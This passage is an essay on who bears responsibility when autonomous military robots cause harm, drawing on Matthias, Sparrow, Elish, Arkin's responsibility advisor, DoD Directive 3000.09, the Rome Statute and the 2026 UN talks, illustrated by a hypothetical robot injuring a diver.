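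### Responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only to the extent that they can control it, which requires them to be able to predict it. A machine that learns while it works can develop rules that nobody wrote or can predict. If it then hurts someone, it would be unjust to blame its maker or operator, and there would be no point in blaming the machine itself.

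Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, reply that designers can keep this kind of learning out of the parts of a robot that apply its ethical rules. In their design, the rules are written out so that people can inspect them. The rules can change between missions but not during one, and the operator must know about every change before launch. The NPS group similarly keeps the mission graph fixed and readable.

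Neither approach helps in the diver case, because the rule "do not drop the tube unless the area is clear" was readable and the mistake was in the learned detector used to check whether the area was clear.

Still, this detector is less of a problem than the machines Matthias had in mind. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes static systems, which stop learning before deployment, from those that keep learning in use. Engineers can test a static detector and expect it to respond to the same input in the same way at sea, but if a detector keeps learning, earlier tests may no longer apply.

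People can also foresee how often a type of accident will happen without foreseeing any particular one. If there is a diver in Area A on one mission in 50 and the search misses one diver in 100, the robot will drop the tube with an undetected diver in the area about once in 5,000 missions. An operator who approves 50 missions a year would expect this about once a century, while a navy that runs 5,000 a year would expect it about once a year. The navy therefore has more reason than any single operator to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and to answer for that decision.

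The estimate is only as reliable as the trials. If one diver in five uses a rebreather and the detector always misses those divers, the figure becomes at least once in 250 missions. An engineer could have discovered this without understanding the neural network, by asking a diver what equipment people use in the area. The injury therefore looks more like ordinary carelessness than a gap in responsibility.

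Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for each death. He considers three candidates for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned the military about the weapon's limits. The commanding officer did not choose the target, and the more freely the weapon chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Punishing the machine would mean nothing because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

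Arkin and colleagues point out that armed forces already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun that defends ships, and that most people do not consider them unethical. Autonomy alone therefore does not remove responsibility, but Sparrow objects to weapons whose choices are much less predictable.

The NPS group replied in 2013 that its robots are only semi-autonomous, because when they recognise a legal problem they stop or refer it to a commander. This answers Sparrow only when the robot does recognise the problem. The robot above the diver did not, so it had no reason to stop.

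Responsibility may also be easier to assign than a weapon's autonomy suggests. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a *New York Times* investigation that reported that software on the drone selected a specific target, apparently propane tanks, after human operators directed it to the petrol station. The people who sent an armed drone there could foresee that it might kill civilians, whichever object the software selected.

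The disagreement with Sparrow is hardest to settle when everyone has been careful. A commander might approve a weapon with an error rate of one in 10,000, knowing that it will eventually kill the wrong person. The commander is responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow would say that a wrongful death in war also requires someone who decided to kill that person and can justify it. People who think responsibility for the risk is enough will find the NPS argument much more persuasive.

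### The operator as a crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will too easily blame the nearest human operator for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame.

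The Uber crash in Tempe had some of these features. Uber had chosen to delay emergency braking and to switch off Volvo's own system. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The woman behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Some of the blame was fair, because she had been looking away from the road, but she was the only person a court punished.

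The NPS method could make this worse. After the diver's injury, investigators would find one signature on the orders and a complete record of the operator rehearsing every run. It would be much harder for them to find the meeting where someone decided not to pay for trials with rebreathers.

The NPS method gives the operator more control than a safety driver has. The operator can take time to read the orders, ask for changes and refuse to launch, and never has to take over within a second. But the operator has this control only if they are truly free to refuse. An officer whose superior wants the robot launched by noon, and who has no access to the test reports, has little choice but to approve the mission.

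The people who build military AI do not always have what they need to inform that decision. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. The office that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines had filled three of its ten positions. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but an operator would want to know a system's risks and whether anyone will monitor it before accepting responsibility for it.

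### What meaningful human control requires

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for sufficient human control. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others could fairly blame them for those effects.

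The robot tracked its operator's reasons only in part. The operator wanted it to hold back whenever a person was in danger, but it held back whenever it detected bubbles, whether or not anyone was in danger. The two conditions coincide in most cases, so the robot usually behaved as intended.

Tracing fails less obviously, because nobody had all the relevant information. The operator understood the mission and knew that the robot would drop the tube after a clear search, but did not know about the bubbles. The engineers understood the detector and knew which divers it had been exposed to, but did not know about the tube. The NPS division of labour encourages this gap in knowledge because it is designed so that the operator need not read what happens inside a behaviour.

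The best remedy is probably to state the relevant limits in the behaviour's contract in words an operator can use. For example, "Tested only with divers who give off bubbles" is short enough to read before launch, whereas "99% detection in trials" leaves out that limit, which is the most important fact.

Lokhorst and van den Hoven argue in *Responsibility for Military Robots* (2012) that designers share responsibility for what a military robot does. The NPS group relies on this idea of design responsibility in step 7 of its argument. Sharing responsibility this way is sensible, but who deserves most of the blame depends on facts that can't be learned from the signature on the orders.

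| What investigators find | Who deserves most of the blame |
|---|---|
| The contract warned about rebreathers, and the operator launched beside a diving school | The operator |
| The engineers knew about the weakness and left it out of the contract | The engineers |
| The engineers asked for more trials, and their managers refused | The managers |
| Someone updated the detector after approval and told nobody | Whoever released the update |
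| Nobody knew, and reasonable enquiries would not have revealed it | Nobody, although somebody should still pay and explain |

In the United States, a manufacturer may avoid liability even when its design was poor. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the case of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash at sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. If the Navy had approved trials with ordinary divers only, the detector's maker could use the same defence, and the diver would have to seek compensation from the government.

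### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Arkin and colleagues propose that the operator explicitly accept responsibility before an armed robot leaves. Their responsibility advisor is software that explains the mission's rules on lethal force and will not authorise the mission until the operator has accepted them. They built a prototype in MissionLab.

The advisor first checks the operator's training and whether any prohibitions on the use of force have changed since then. The operator confirms that they understand every prohibition. The advisor then shows each obligation to use lethal force in this mission. Each must come with an explanation of why the attack is militarily necessary, how the robot will identify a legitimate target, and how it will keep its response proportionate. The operator ticks these obligations one at a time and can ask for more detail.

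The software also looks for similar past missions and shows what expert ethicists thought of them. The operator must confirm that they have considered those opinions before giving final authorisation. If someone later wants to override a constraint that is stopping the robot from acting, the advisor warns them of the consequences and requires them to accept responsibility for the override as well.

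Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that this won't solve every problem of responsibility. They also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them for the machine, so their scheme depends less on one operator than it first appears.

Because ticking a box does not change what the robot will do, the advisor adds control only if its explanations lead some operators to change or cancel a mission they would otherwise have launched. A box marked "the search may miss divers who use rebreathers" could do that, but one marked "I accept responsibility for any injuries" could not, because it contains no information about the mission.

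The advisor mainly covers reasons for using lethal force, so it would have had nothing to show the operator of an unarmed robot. It would be worth extending it to show the known limits of each behaviour, but operators may stop reading if the list is long. In the experiments on formal specifications, people tended to approve too readily even when approval was their only task. Navies could measure this tendency by giving operators practice missions with planted faults and counting how many they reject.

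Consent does not always make it fair to hold someone responsible. An officer who agrees to take the blame for a detector that nobody has properly tested still cannot foresee its mistakes. The diver did not agree to the risk, so the officer's consent should not reduce what the diver can claim from the navy or the manufacturer.

### The Pentagon's directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. The version that took effect on 25 January 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense, 2023). The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

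Approving a mission in advance could therefore count as human judgment, which suits the NPS method. The directive also requires a weapon to stay within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request further input from an operator. This requirement closely resembles an NPS constraint with a fallback.

The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. It does not specify how much an operator must know about a target detector to meet that standard.

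The approval process spreads responsibility well beyond the operator. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The exceptions include some defensive weapons that work under an operator's supervision and attack only objects, such as incoming missiles. If engineers later change an approved weapon's algorithms or intended environment enough to take it outside the original approval, it needs new reviews.

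None of this would help the diver, because the directive excludes unarmed vehicles. A heavy tube can injure someone as badly as a weapon, but the robot carrying it would fall under ordinary safety rules and injury law.

A newer version may already have replaced the 2023 directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads responsible and accountable for its obligations at every level of command.

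Other US guidance is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Someone who only monitors is more exposed to the kind of blame that Elish describes, because they have to object after the machine has begun to act.

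Allied policies use similarly flexible wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's principles require clear human responsibility.

### Command responsibility

International criminal law has a more exact standard for commanders. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The article also requires that the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent, stop or report them.

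This rule is much narrower than the naval tradition the NPS group relies on, in which the commander answers for whatever the unit does. It also fits robots poorly, because it makes commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates, and a robot cannot have the guilty state of mind that a crime requires. Prosecutors could apply the rule if a human subordinate deliberately misused a robot, but not if the robot simply attacked the wrong ship.

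Prosecutors could instead charge the commander directly. A conviction under the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so the commander must have meant to cause the harm or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who launched a robot with a 1% chance of attacking the wrong ship would usually not meet that test, but might still be guilty of a lesser offence under national military law. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, and a peacetime accident with a diver would not be a war crime.

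Being out of contact can also help a commander's defence. In 2016 the court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed murder, rape and pillage in the Central African Republic. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. They found, among other errors, that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate and punish troops in another country. An operator who cannot reach a submerged robot has even less power to intervene, and so has to take most of the available measures before launch.

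### The 2026 UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, describes an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026.

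*UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters) reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block a treaty.

The result resembles that of the previous review conference in December 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that 40 countries were then calling for new law, but that the conference agreed only to ten more days of talks. Support for binding rules seems to have grown a good deal since. In September 2026, according to Outlook India, governments also agreed on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which a treaty would need.

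In a separate understanding between the United States and China, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. News reports in November 2026 described a broader understanding between the two countries on human involvement in military decisions. A rule of that kind would have to settle whether a person must confirm each target, or whether it is enough for an operator to sign the orders several days before the robot finds one.
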